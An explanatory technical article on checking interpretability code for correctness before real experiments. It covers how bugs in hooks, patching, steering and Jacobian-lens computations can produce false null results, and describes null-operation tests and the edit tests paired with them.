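# Testing interpretability tools for correctness before real experiments

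## What do interpretability tools compute, and what is there to test?

Interpretability tools are programs that read and edit the internal activations of neural networks. A language model takes in text and produces a probability for every word that might come next. Along the way it computes a very large number of unlabeled intermediate values, called activations. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these values represent and which of them the output depends on. They record activations, multiply them by matrices, overwrite some of them, and compare the model's output before and after. The code for these steps can have bugs, like any other code. Testing a tool for correctness means checking, before the real experiment, that its code performs the calculation the researcher wrote down.

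### Where a tool attaches to a model

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector (a list of numbers of fixed length) for each token position. This vector, called the residual stream, passes through a stack of layers, or blocks, each of which reads from it and adds something to it. *J-Space* (2026), an introductory article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, explains that these additions come from attention, which moves information between token positions, and from an MLP, a small network that processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model normalises the vector to a standard size and multiplies it by the unembedding, a fixed matrix W_U with one row for each token in the vocabulary. This produces the logits, one score per token, which the softmax function turns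 into probabilities that sum to one.

The residual stream at position t after layer ℓ is usually written h_ℓ,t. In Olmo 3 7B, an open model with 32 layers, it is a vector with 4,096 entries.

Researchers access these vectors through hooks. A hook is a function that the programmer attaches to a part of the model. Whenever that part runs, the library passes its output to the hook, which can store or replace it. It can be unclear whether "layer 12" means the vector entering a block or the one leaving it. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, a published set of lens files, notes that Anthropic's reference code stores the vector leaving a block, so a hook on the vector entering it gives results for the neighbouring layer. Both vectors have 4,096 entries, so the mix-up doesn't cause any later step to fail.

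### Patching and steering

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a model with the activation recorded in another, to see how the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the example of a model completing "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves some activations, for example the MLP outputs. She then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, replaces one layer's MLP output with the saved one, and looks at the logits for "Paris" and "Rome". The patched output typically lies somewhere between those of the two unpatched runs. Repeating this for every layer shows where the model handles the landmark. Setting an activation to zero, a form of ablation, is cruder because it removes everything the activation carried, including the fact that the sentence is in English. Patching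 isolates the effect of the landmark because the prompts differ in nothing else.

Steering does not require a second run. The researcher picks a vector v and a strength α and replaces the activation h with h + αv at one or more layers and positions. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper from Anthropic, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce and colleagues (2026) steered models this way with vectors for single words such as "lightning" and asked them whether they could detect an injected thought. Across 100 concepts, the model named the injected one in more than half of the trials.

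### The logit lens and the Jacobian lens

Patching and steering change activations. A lens translates an activation into words. The logit lens applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding to an intermediate activation, as if no further layers followed:

logit lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ))

This works fairly well near the end of the model. In earlier layers it often gives gibberish, because the later layers both add information and change how the model encodes it, so the final decoder reads a vector in the wrong coordinates.

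Gurnee and colleagues correct for this with a Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of one vector with respect to another. Row i, column j says how output i responds to input j. If a function turns (x₁, x₂) into (x₁ + 3x₂, x₂), its Jacobian has the rows (1, 3) and (0, 1), and the 3 means that a small increase in x₂ raises the first output by three times as much. In a transformer the input is the residual stream at some layer and position, and the output is the residual stream at the final layer. A small change at position t can affect position t itself and later ones, but never earlier ones, because attention in these models only looks back. The Jacobian lens averages over all of these effects:

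J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ]

The average E runs over prompts, source positions t, and target positions t′ ≥ t. A three-token prompt has six pairs of positions. According to the README of *jacobian-lens*, Anthropic's reference code, the paper's lenses were computed from 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens. If every position is included, each sequence contributes 8,256 pairs, and each J_ℓ is an average of more than eight million Jacobians. Gurnee and colleagues average because the Jacobian for one prompt reflects both the model's general tendency to put a concept into words and how it uses that concept in that prompt.

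The readout then has the same form as before, with the matrix inserted:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Each row of the product W_U J_ℓ is a lens vector, a direction in the residual stream that corresponds to one token. Researchers can steer a model along this direction, and Gurnee and colleagues also use pairs of lens vectors to swap one concept for another.

Suppose, as a small example, that the residual stream has two entries and the vocabulary has three tokens, "spider", "legs" and "web", with unembedding rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1). The activation is h = (1, 2). Assume that normalisation only divides a vector by its size, which doesn't change the ranking, so the scores here omit it. The logit lens gives scores of 1, 2 and −1, so "legs" comes first. If J has rows (1, 3) and (0, 1), then Jh = (7, 2), the scores become 7, 2 and 5, and "spider" comes first. The lens vector for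 "spider" is (1, 3), and its dot product with h is also 7. If a programmer transposes J by mistake, the product becomes (1, 5), the scores become 1, 5 and −4, and "legs" comes first again. This answer is readable but wrong, and the mistake raises no error because J is square.

In the same example, the effect of steering depends on how the direction is scaled. With α = 0.5, adding α(1, 3) to h gives (1.5, 3.5) and raises the score of "spider" from 7 to 12. *Jacobian Lens Playground*, an online demonstration, adds a normalised direction instead. If that means scaling the vector to length one, as it usually does, the same α raises the score only to about 8.6. Both definitions of steering are reasonable, but a strength copied from one program to the other produces a much weaker or stronger edit.

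The two lenses can give very different readouts on a real model. *J-Space* applies both to Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model with 34 layers, on the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, the lower layers shown give continuations such as "been", "not" and "a"; "spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. The Jacobian lens already ranks "spiders" first at layers 22 to 24, and its readout then shifts to "legs" and "claws".

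*Anthropic's J-Lens*, an engineer's analysis on the forum LessWrong, describes the standard way to compute J_ℓ. It uses backpropagation, the procedure neural-network libraries use to compute derivatives from the output backwards. The program places a 1 at coordinate i of the final-layer vector, at every valid target position at once, and runs backpropagation down to layer ℓ, which returns row i of the Jacobian. The same pass gives row i for all earlier layers. For Olmo 3 7B, the Jacobian has 4,096 rows, so each prompt requires 4,096 backward passes if the program computes the rows one at a time.

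### Why the Jacobian lens makes a good test case

The Jacobian lens dates from July 2026, and many people have already rebuilt it. *JLence* reimplements it from the written description and runs it on four Qwen and Gemma models. *jspace-lenses* provides matrices for a Qwen and a Llama model, fitted with a randomised estimator instead of the row-by-row calculation. *The Jacobian lens*, a chapter of an online course, reports fitting 23 layers of a very small Qwen model on a laptop in about eleven hours. *U-Space* (2026) builds on the method, using the averaged Jacobian to study when and why language models are uncertain. It notes that the matrix depends on the model checkpoint but not on the downstream task. This makes a fitted lens convenient to share, but an error in the fitting then affects every study that loads the file.

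Most of the things that go wrong in interpretability code can also go wrong in the few lines that implement this method. A programmer can transpose the derivative or take it with respect to the wrong layer. The average depends on what gets counted and in what order, and the normalisation is easy to leave out. When researchers steer or swap along lens vectors, their edit also has to reach the running model. Even careful readers of the same formula can disagree about the average. The paper describes an expectation over pairs of positions, whereas the reference code sums over target positions and averages only over source positions, so the two matrices differ in scale.

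The developer of the Olmo lenses implemented them incorrectly four times. The mistakes concerned which vector counts as "layer ℓ", which layer serves as the final one, which positions enter the average, and how to combine positions and prompts. Every wrong version produced plausible numbers with sensible-looking structure across tokens, and the developer found the errors only by comparing against someone else's published lens.

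### The oracle problem

In much of programming, the tester knows what the answer should be. A sorting routine that receives 3, 1, 2 has to return 1, 2, 3. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015), a survey of several hundred publications, defines a test oracle as a procedure that distinguishes a program's correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour, and traces the term to work by William Howden in 1978. The oracle problem is the difficulty of obtaining such a procedure. It is worst for programs that people write to find an answer they don't have. Weyuker, whom the survey quotes, called these programs non-testable, and the label fits a Jacobian lens well. A single J_ℓ for Olmo 3 7B has nearly 17 million entries, and nobody can say in advance what any given entry should be.

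The easiest oracle to use is a crash. In their survey, Barr and colleagues class it as an implicit oracle, meaning one that needs no knowledge of the particular program. Checking for crashes doesn't catch the transposed matrix or the hook on the wrong side of a block. For those, a tester needs inputs whose correct output is known, or relations that must hold between outputs whatever their values. Barr and colleagues call such relations metamorphic and give the exponential function as an example. Since eᵃ · e⁻ᵃ = 1, a tester can run the program on 0.3 and −0.3 and check that the results multiply to 1, without knowing either value beforehand.

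A program that mistakenly computes 2ˣ instead of eˣ also passes this test, because 2ᵃ · 2⁻ᵃ is 1 as well. In the survey's terms, the relation is not a sound oracle, because it accepts an incorrect program. Checking a single known value, e¹ ≈ 2.718, would expose the mistake. A test that requires exactly 1 may also reject a correct program, since computers round, and such an oracle is incomplete. Barr and colleagues hold that test oracles cannot in general be both sound and complete, so testers combine several partial ones and choose their tolerances carefully.

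Interpretability code allows more tests of this kind than one might expect. Gurnee and colleagues note that the logit lens is the Jacobian lens with J_ℓ set to the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. A Jacobian lens program that is given the identity must therefore reproduce the logit lens. A patch that overwrites an activation with its existing value must also leave the output unchanged. Neither test requires knowing the correct J_ℓ, but neither would catch the transposed matrix, because the identity is its own transpose and the patch does not use J_ℓ.

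An independently written version of the same program can also serve as an oracle, which Barr and colleagues call a pseudo-oracle. Agreement between the two versions is good evidence of correctness unless both programmers misread the formula in the same way.

### Correctness and validity

Two things can be wrong with an interpretability result. The code may not compute the stated formula, which is a failure of correctness, or the formula may not measure what the researcher wants to know, which is a failure of validity that debugging can't fix.

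There are real doubts about the validity of the Jacobian lens. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic requested, argues that the lens only approximates the model's working memory. It predicts that the lens will miss concepts that have no single token and give some false positives. In reply, one reader tested a released lens on a model with a known hidden behaviour. As a detector, the lens scored 0.746, against 0.690 for a baseline that used little more than word counts, and the gap was smaller than the margin the reader had fixed in advance. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) analyses mathematically under what conditions the averaged Jacobian comes close to the best possible linear readout. The choice between lenses is also a matter of validity, because two lenses can disagree even when both are implemented correctly. The tuned lens, also related to the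 logit lens, learns a map for each layer by training it to match the model's final output. Gurnee and colleagues find that it tends to show the final answer where the Jacobian lens shows the intermediate step.

Activation patching can also be computed correctly and still lead to a false conclusion. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a component C that responds only when A and B are both active. If a researcher copies A's activation from a run where the behaviour occurs into one where it does not, the output does not change, because B is still inactive. The researcher might then wrongly conclude that A plays no part in the behaviour.

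Tests for programming errors address only correctness, but they have to come first because code that computes the wrong matrix gives no evidence for or against the Jacobian lens. *J-Lens*, a post reporting that the Jacobian lens does worse than the logit lens on GPT-2, checked its code before making the comparison, so a critic of that result has to argue about the method or the model before blaming the port.

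## How can a programming error look like a finding of no effect?

A steering or patching experiment works only if the edited vector reaches the running model at the right layer and position, on the right prompt, and with the right direction, sign and size. If a bug breaks any of these conditions, the model usually answers as before or produces nonsense. In both cases the predicted change doesn't appear, and the researcher may conclude that the intervention has no effect.

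Suppose a researcher steers a model on eight prompts at once. On each prompt, the target word's logit starts 3 below the leading word's. A correct edit raises the target word's logit by 5 and doesn't change the leading word's, so the target word comes first on all eight prompts, which she counts as 8 successes out of 8. Each bug below changes that count.

### Edits that never reach the model

In PyTorch, the library behind most interpretability code, a hook replaces a layer's output by returning a new value. If the hook returns nothing, PyTorch keeps the original output. A programmer who writes h = h + αv but forgets the return statement computes the right vector, but the model never uses it. The success count is then 0 out of 8. A researcher who looks only at that count will miss that the logits match those of the unsteered run to the last digit. Such an exact match strongly suggests a bug,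 because even a weak edit normally changes some of the later digits.

The similar line h += αv works without a return statement because it overwrites the stored numbers themselves, but it fails when h is a copy. Suppose the hook first converts h to 32-bit numbers for greater precision. If a small test model already uses 32-bit numbers, PyTorch's conversion returns the same array, so the edit affects the model. Large models usually run in 16-bit numbers, so the conversion creates a copy. The hook then edits the copy while the model continues with the original, so code that worked on the small model does nothing on the large one.

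### Edits that land in the wrong place

A transformer layer outputs a tensor (an array of numbers) with three axes: prompt, position and coordinate. In older versions of transformers, Hugging Face's library of language models, many layers wrapped this tensor in a tuple, a Python container, and hooks unwrapped it with `output[0]`. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025), which describes a library that gives different models a common interface, reports that Qwen and Llama layers have returned the bare tensor since transformers 4.54. It says the change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments but gives no count.

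The bugs raise no error because output[0] is valid for both a tuple and a bare tensor. It gives the whole batch when the output is a tuple, but only the first prompt when the output is a bare tensor. A hook that sets h = output[0] and then runs h += αv used to steer all eight prompts, and now it steers only the first. The count of steered prompts drops to 1 out of 8 and the average gain falls from 5 logits to about 0.6, which looks like a weak effect. Testing the hook on a single prompt doesn't reveal the problem, because the first prompt is then the whole batch.

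Other code fails visibly after the same change. sbhavani (2026), in *fix(examples): te_llama compatibility with transformers >= 4.57*, repaired an NVIDIA example whose custom Llama layer still returned a tuple. The model passed that tuple to the next layer, which crashed because it needed a tensor operation that tuples lack. sbhavani dates the change to version 4.57, not 4.54. Because the sources disagree, printing the type and shape of a layer's output in the installed version is safer than relying on a version number. When Dumas's library loads a model, it checks the shapes of the outputs and whether interventions change the result. Dumas says these checks caught the problem on the day of the release.

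An edit can also land on the wrong token. Prompts in a batch rarely have the same length, so the software adds padding tokens to the shorter ones. If the padding comes at the end, the index −1 points to a padding token in every prompt except the longest. Tokens cannot attend to later tokens, so an edit there cannot affect the logits at the last real token, and the gain on those prompts is exactly zero. The count may again be 1 out of 8. Putting the padding at the start avoids this error but can cause others. For example, the GitHub user louislichen reports in *Batch vs single prompt outputs differ when using ReplacementModel* that batched prompts gave different results from the same prompts run one at a time.

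Editing the wrong layer can also look like a finding of no effect. There is no attention after the last block, so information can't move between positions from there on. If an off-by-one error shifts an edit at the word "spider" from the input of the last block to its output, the edit cannot reach the final token, where the researcher reads the answer.

An intervention can also fail silently during text generation. Most libraries store the results for earlier tokens and process only one new token at a time. A hook that edits positions 12 to 20 works while the model processes the prompt. On later passes the tensor has a single position, so the slice from 12 to 20 selects nothing, and Python raises no error. If the researcher meant to steer every generated token, almost none of the intended intervention takes place.

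### Wrong direction, sign or size

The edit may reach the right place but point in the wrong direction, for example because a programmer looked up the wrong token's lens vector or transposed the Jacobian. The angle between the wrong direction and the right one determines how much of the intended edit is left. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost perpendicular, so very little of it may be left.

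The reason is short. Take two vectors of length one, u and w, and choose coordinates so that u = (1, 0, …, 0). Their cosine is then simply w₁, the first entry of w. The squares of w's entries add up to 1:

w₁² + w₂² + … + w_d² = 1

If w points in a random direction, its squared entries all have the same average, 1/d, so the cosine is typically about 1/√d in size. For d = 4,096, the width of Olmo 3 7B, this is 1/64, or about 0.016. If the target logit responds only to the intended direction, and in proportion to the edit, a gain of 5 logits shrinks to a change of about 0.08, which is as likely to be negative as positive. The count is 0 out of 8. Making up for the loss would take an edit 64 times as strong, which would probably wreck the model's output.

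The estimate assumes that the directions are unrelated, but directions for similar concepts are related. *JLence* used lens vectors to swap "France" for "China" inside several models, then applied the same swap to a question about Germany's capital. In a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, "Beijing" became the answer with a probability of 0.72. A programmer who picks the wrong country's vector may therefore still see a sizeable effect, while one who reads the wrong row of a file probably won't, because the vector in that row is likely to be unrelated.

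If a bug makes an edit use an arbitrary wrong direction, the edit should perform about as well as one that uses a random direction. Random directions are a common control in these experiments, so the bug would produce a result of "no better than the random control". JLence produced such a result when it removed 40 lens directions from the Gemma model to test whether multi-step reasoning would suffer most. Reasoning scores fell by 35.6%, against 31.8% after the removal of a random set. The developer attributes this to the model's size, since the original paper studied much larger models. The results on simpler, automatic tasks make an arbitrary mix-up of directions less likely. Scores on those tasks fell by 17.4% with the lens directions removed and 42.9% with the random set removed, and two arbitrary sets would be unlikely to differ that much.

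Researchers often compute a steering vector by subtracting the average activation on one set of prompts from the average on another, so they can easily reverse its sign by swapping the two sets. In the running example, the target logit then falls by 5 instead of rising by 5. The success count is 0 out of 8, the same as if the hook had never run, because it records only whether the target word won and ignores how far its logit fell. The average change in the logit would reveal the mistake, since −5 is a large effect.

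Sometimes even the average hides a sign error. Principal component analysis, a common way to find the main direction in a set of activations, leaves the sign of that direction arbitrary. If a program runs it separately at each of eight layers and the sign is reversed at four of them, the edits can largely cancel, so the logit hardly moves even though each edit alone would have had an effect.

The right strength depends on the length of the activation. Suppose the residual stream vector has length 100 and a perpendicular edit of length 20 produces the 5-logit gain. If the programmer has scaled v to length one and sets α = 1, the edit is a twentieth of the required size and yields about 0.25 logits. With α = 1,000, the edit is ten times as long as the original vector, so when the model normalises the sum before using it, the original content shrinks to about a tenth of its former size. The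 model then loses most of its information about the prompt and is likely to produce gibberish. Both strengths score 0 out of 8, and a researcher who tries only these two will report that steering doesn't work at any strength.

Gibberish is also weak evidence that an edit affected its intended target. When JLence removed active lens directions from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the model's answers on automatic tasks degraded into a mixture of languages, but removing the same number of random directions did at least as much damage.

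### Faults on Apple computers

A bug in the underlying software can produce a false finding of no effect even when the researcher's own code is correct. Several reports of such bugs concern Metal Performance Shaders (MPS), which PyTorch uses to run computations on the graphics processor in Apple computers.

The GitHub user pbalogh, in *MPS (Apple Silicon) backend produces silently incorrect model outputs*, describes a fault in GPT-2 small, a model that many interpretability studies use. The prompt was "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right answer is "Mary". pbalogh ran the same code twice in TransformerLens, a popular interpretability library, once on the computer's main processor and once through MPS:

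| | Main processor | MPS |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Mary" | 67.7% | 0.00% |
| Probability of "John" | 2.4% | 0.01% |
| Logit of "Mary" minus logit of "John" | +3.36 | −0.99 |
| Most likely next word | "Mary" | "the" |

There was no error message, and "the" is a grammatical continuation. In patching experiments on this task, researchers measure how far a patch restores or destroys the model's preference for "Mary". When run through MPS, the model had no such preference, so a component that matters could easily look irrelevant. pbalogh ran about 100 patching experiments before noticing the problem, but does not say what they seemed to show.

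The cause remains uncertain. The computer was an M4 Mac mini running macOS 26.2, PyTorch 2.8.0 and TransformerLens 2.17.0. pbalogh blames PyTorch, citing dozens of open reports of silently wrong MPS results, but does not identify the operation responsible. The thread contains no confirmed diagnosis or fix. *MPS SDPA Attention Kernel Regression on A14-class (M1) in macOS 26.3.1*, a post on Apple's developer forum, describes wrong output from an audio model under macOS 26. That fault affected M1 chips and not later ones, so it doesn't explain a failure on an M4. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* page lists HookedTransformer, the class pbalogh used, as deprecated from version 3.0, but replacing it won't necessarily fix the problem if the fault is in PyTorch.

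An MPS fault can also be obvious. mistovek016, in *[Bug Report] Qwen gives nonsensical output when used on 'mps'*, got mostly Chinese gibberish from a Qwen model on a MacBook and normal text from the same model on a cloud GPU. A researcher would notice that fault before running 100 experiments. pbalogh's case was worse for research because the output looked normal.

Simon (2025), in *the bug that taught me more about PyTorch*, traced a different MPS fault to its cause. Simon was training a sparse autoencoder, a small network whose encoder represents each input as a few active features out of many and whose decoder rebuilds the input from those features. The training error stopped falling much too early, and Simon spent days changing settings before looking at the weights. The decoder was learning, but the encoder's weights had stayed exactly at their initial values.

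The encoder received gradients as large as 2.35 million. It learned normally under plain gradient descent and froze only under Adam, the usual training algorithm. Adam keeps a running average of the gradients and another of their squares, and divides the first by the square root of the second. For the encoder, the average of the squares was exactly zero, which is impossible when the gradients are nonzero.

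Simon had initialised the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, which left its numbers in an unusual order in memory. Two PyTorch operations could not write to memory in that order on MPS. They computed the right result in a temporary buffer but never copied it back. One should have updated Adam's running average of the squared gradients, and the other the encoder's weights. If only the first had failed, Adam would have divided by almost zero and the weights would have exploded, which anyone would notice. Because the second failed too, the weights did not change.

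This is the same kind of error as the hook without a return statement, but it is in the library's code. A researcher who had not seen earlier runs succeed, as Simon had, might have concluded that the method finds poor features in this data. PyTorch 2.4 fixed the two operations, and macOS 15 removed the underlying limitation. Simon found that operations that fill a tensor with random numbers still had the fault in PyTorch 2.10 on older versions of macOS.

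There is less evidence for a third fault, in which MPS returns an all-zero Jacobian. JLence calls the bug documented but gives no link or version, and avoids PyTorch's jacrev and vmap on Apple hardware because of it. If J_ℓ is zero, every lens vector W_U J_ℓ is also zero, so steering by adding α times that vector changes nothing at any strength. In models whose final normalisation only rescales the vector, the readout also gives every token a logit of zero and therefore the same probability. Someone who only steers will see a clean null result and miss the uniform readout that would reveal the fault.

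### How common silent errors are

Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues (2021), in *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks*, searched for errors of this kind in Keras, a widely used interface for building neural networks. Among 1,168 closed bug reports, they found 77 reproducible silent bugs (about 7%). The largest group was 23 wrong calculations, 13 of which had the highest of four impact levels, meaning they changed the model's results.

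One of the milder bugs was in Keras, which averaged the error over batches without weighting them by size. Given a batch of two examples with an average error of 10 and a batch of one example with an error of 9, it reported 9.5 instead of 9.67, the average over all three examples. Interpretability code that averages Jacobians over prompts of different lengths can easily make the same mistake. The developer of the Olmo lenses got four things wrong, including how to combine positions and prompts.

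Newer work suggests that the problem is no smaller in PyTorch. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler*, studied torch.compile, which rewrites models to make them run faster. Of 138 high-priority reports about the compiler, 57 described wrong outputs without any error message, almost as many as described crashes. Of the 116 confirmed bugs of this type that they examined, about a fifth involved operations that overwrite a tensor in place, typically where two names refer to the same memory. A hook that runs h = output[0] and then h += αv does this. Five existing testing tools together caught only 33.8% of the bugs in a benchmark that Li and colleagues built.

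Many silent bugs are outside the model. *torchtest2* (2026), which describes a tool that checks PyTorch models before training, sorted 27 silent bugs from two published collections. A tool that examines the model could catch only 6 of them. The other 21 were in the surrounding code, such as the training loop, data loading or the framework itself. In one of the 6, an attention module kept dropout, the random zeroing of activations during training, switched on during evaluation. Two runs on the same input then differ by chance, and the noise can hide a small effect.

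One of the 21 was an accuracy score computed on arrays of mismatched shape. If 100 predictions form a column and 100 labels form a row, PyTorch can compare every prediction with every label, which makes 10,000 comparisons instead of 100. If half the labels are "yes" and half are "no", perfect predictions then score 50%, the same as guessing, because only half of the comparisons match. Checking the model or the hook would not reveal the cause.

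*TTrace* (2025) reproduced 11 silent bugs in software that trains models across many processors, and its tool found 3 more in the latest releases. In several, an operation received an input that was out of date, wrongly scaled or in the wrong layout, much like the misplaced and mis-sized edits above.

These studies show that a run without an error message is poor evidence that the calculation was right. They don't measure what share of null results are caused by bugs. Their collections contain only errors that somebody noticed and reported, so the errors that are hardest to notice are missing, and none of the studies included interpretability experiments.

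### Whether null results get less debugging

Researchers may check a null result less carefully than a surprising positive one. If a steering vector makes a model speak fluent French for no apparent reason, someone will want to know why. But when a vector does nothing, researchers can easily conclude that it doesn't represent what they thought. Because many ideas in interpretability fail, they may accept that explanation without looking for a bug.

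This is conjecture, since none of the studies above measured how long people look for bugs after different kinds of results. The roughly 100 experiments that pbalogh ran before finding the MPS fault fit the idea, but one case proves little, and the results of those experiments may not have been null. Tambon and colleagues suggest that users who notice something odd may blame their own code before the framework. Simon's account supports this. Simon started searching because the same design had trained well many times before, which made the poor result surprising.

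How much researchers check a result may depend on what they expected rather than on whether the result is null. JLence's developer expected removing lens directions to damage reasoning selectively, because the original paper had reported that effect. When the effect did not appear, the developer varied the number of directions and the range of layers, added random controls and repeated the test on larger models. A researcher who gets a null result in a new experiment has no earlier success to compare it with, and so has much less reason to make these checks.

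## Which operations should change nothing, and what do they test?

Nobody can work out the correct output of most model edits in advance, but a few edits should leave the output unchanged. A null-operation test runs one of these edits and compares the logits with those of an unedited run. If the logits differ, the tool probably has a bug that would also affect real experiments.

The tester first runs the unedited model twice on the same input to check that the baseline is stable. If the two runs differ, for instance because dropout is still on, the tester can't require an exact match in later tests.

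| Operation | Required match |
|---|---|
| Attach hooks that only record | Bit-exact |
| Patch a run with its own activations | Bit-exact |
| Steer with strength zero | Bit-exact |
| Swap two coordinates under the identity permutation, which leaves both in place | Bit-exact or within a tolerance, depending on the code |
| Replace an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction plus its error | Within a tolerance |
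| Run a prompt alone and in a padded batch | Within a tolerance |

A bit-exact match means all logits agree to the last digit the computer stores. A tolerance is the largest difference the tester will accept, chosen beforehand. Exact tests are stricter, since a test with a tolerance of 0.01 would miss a faulty edit that moves the logits by 0.005.

### Tests that can demand an exact match

A hook that only records does no arithmetic on the layer's output, so adding it should leave the model's output exactly the same. If the output changes, the hook may have overwritten the activation in place. Or the library may have switched to a different attention routine to expose the values being recorded, in which case the run without the hook should use that routine too.

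In self-patching, the researcher saves the activations at one layer, runs the same prompt again and writes the saved values back. Copying doesn't round the values unless the tool stores them in a less precise format. Because activations differ from place to place, the test can detect a tool that saves at one place and writes at another. For example, the logits change if the tool saves the vector entering a block and writes it over the vector leaving that block. The test can't detect a tool that saves and writes at the same wrong place, because the logits stay the same.

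Steering with strength zero computes h + 0·v, which equals the activation h exactly if every entry of the steering vector v is finite. The test correctly fails if an entry is infinite, because the result is then undefined, or if the hook changes the activation in some other way, such as rescaling it. But the result is the same for every finite v, so the test can't distinguish the right direction from a wrong one.

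The swap needs a little more algebra. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues place two lens vectors side by side in a matrix V and compute the coordinates c = V†h. Here V† is the pseudoinverse, which finds how much of each lens vector the activation contains. They then set

h_patched = h + V(σ(c) − c)

where σ exchanges the two coordinates. If σ leaves them in place, the bracket is exactly zero and h doesn't change. A programmer could also remove the old component and add the new one, computing h − Vc + Vσ(c). That formula is mathematically the same but rounds at each step, so it needs a tolerance.

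Swapping an activation's two lens coordinates twice should return the original activation, which tests whether the code computes the pseudoinverse V† correctly. For example, let the lens vectors be (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and let h = (2.6, 0.8), which has coordinates 2 and 1. The first swap gives (2.2, 1.6) and the second returns (2.6, 0.8). If the programmer uses the transpose of V instead of its pseudoinverse, the first swap gives (2.44, 1.12) and the second gives (2.408, 1.184) instead of (2.6, 0.8). The faulty code still passes a test with the identity permutation, because that permutation makes the change to the activation zero whatever the coordinates are.

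### Tests that need a tolerance

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation x only approximately, as x̂. Researchers who want to edit its features often put x̂ into the model and add back the error x − x̂, so that only their edit changes the output. Without an edit, the sum should be x, but rounding can make it slightly different. If a computer kept only three significant digits, with x = 0.0123 and x̂ = 1.00, the error would round to −0.988, and adding it to x̂ would give 0.012 instead of 0.0123.

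An untrained autoencoder, or one trained for another layer, also passes this test, because the error term makes up for whatever the autoencoder gets wrong. The test covers only the code that inserts the sum of the reconstruction and the error term.

Batching changes the order in which the computer adds numbers. On the same three-digit computer, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 is lost in rounding, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. PyTorch's documentation page *Numerical accuracy* (2021) says that the first result of a batched matrix multiplication may not be bit-for-bit identical to the result of the same multiplication done alone. A reply in the PyTorch forum thread *Batch size changes (Linear) layer output values* says that different batch sizes probably use different algorithms, and that PyTorch is meant to give repeatable results only at a fixed batch size.

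The mismatch can affect nearly every value. The GitHub user Optimox ran a Llama 3 model on 256 tokens and then on 257. The extra token came last, so it couldn't influence the earlier positions through attention. Two runs on 256 tokens matched exactly, but adding the extra token left as few as 2.4% of the values at those positions identical. Someone who replied on the same page advised against comparing the values exactly.

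A tester can check whether rounding explains a mismatch by repeating the test in 64-bit numbers, which hold about 16 digits rather than the 7 that 32-bit numbers hold. A rounding difference of 0.001 should then shrink to roughly a billionth of that size, while a padding bug will usually leave the difference about as large as before. In the forum thread, the person who replied found that all the comparisons were equal in 64-bit numbers.

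If the model is too large for that, the tester can measure the normal variation across many padding lengths. *Bug Report*, a Hugging Face user's account of a padding fault, includes such a sweep for Google's open model Gemma 4 12B, on a prompt with one image. The model ran in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. Most padding lengths changed the next-token logits by no more than about 0.5. Seven padding positions at the start changed the logits by up to 40, and the most likely next token became a special token for audio. Lengths of 6 and 8 were fine, so a test with a single padding length would probably have missed the fault.

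These failures can come from the model's own code rather than the interpretability tool. GPT-2, for example, has a learned vector for each absolute position. Four padding tokens at the start move the first word from position 0 to position 4 unless the program corrects the numbering. *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects*, a study of Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, found that even a little padding shifts their internal activations. Rounding could explain a small shift, but it is less likely to explain the study's other findings, which include lower-quality text from the smaller models and weaker safety guardrails.

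The batch test is more useful if the researcher also runs it with the edit switched on. In the earlier example with eight prompts, the faulty hook steered only the first. Each prompt gains 5 logits when run alone, but seven of them gain nothing in the batch, a difference too large to be rounding error.

### Tests that must change something

A hook that never runs passes all six null-operation tests. PyTorch runs a module's hooks when code calls the module itself, but not when code calls its `forward` method directly. The tool then does nothing, so the output stays exactly the same. Counting how often the hook runs would expose this fault, but not the missing return statement described earlier.

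Each null-operation test therefore needs a partner that must change the output:

- For recording hooks, record two different prompts and check that the saved activations exist and differ.
- For self-patching, patch in activations from a different prompt.
- For steering, add a random vector ten times as long as the activation.
- For the swap, exchange two coordinates that are clearly unequal.
- For the autoencoder, leave out the error term.
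- For the padded batch, change a real token in one prompt. Only that prompt's logits should move by more than the tolerance.

A large edit can have little or no effect even when the tool works correctly. In many models, multiplying the final residual stream vector by ten leaves the logits almost unchanged, because the final normalisation undoes the scaling. GPT-2's normalisation also subtracts the average of the entries, which cancels any constant added to all of them. An edit in a random direction avoids both problems. The tester also has to read the logits at a position that the edit can affect.

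The nnterp library's *Model Validation & Testing* describes the checks that run when a user loads a model with attention probabilities enabled. The library checks that these probabilities have the right shape and sum to one for each token. It then modifies them and checks that the model's output changes. The first two checks would pass even if the model did not use the array that the library exposes.

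A more demanding test is to replace the whole residual stream at one layer, at every position, with the residual stream from the same layer of another run of the same length. The output must then match the other run's output, because in a standard transformer the later layers use only the residual stream they receive, fixed weights and position numbers.

Suppose the Louvre prompt gives "Paris" a logit of 15.2 and "Rome" 9.1, and the Colosseum prompt gives them 8.7 and 14.9. If both prompts have the same number of tokens, patching the Louvre run's entire residual stream into the Colosseum run must give 15.2 and 9.1. The match should be bit-exact if both runs use the same batch size and number format. If the result is still 8.7 and 14.9, the patch did not take effect. Values in between suggest that it changed only some of the positions.

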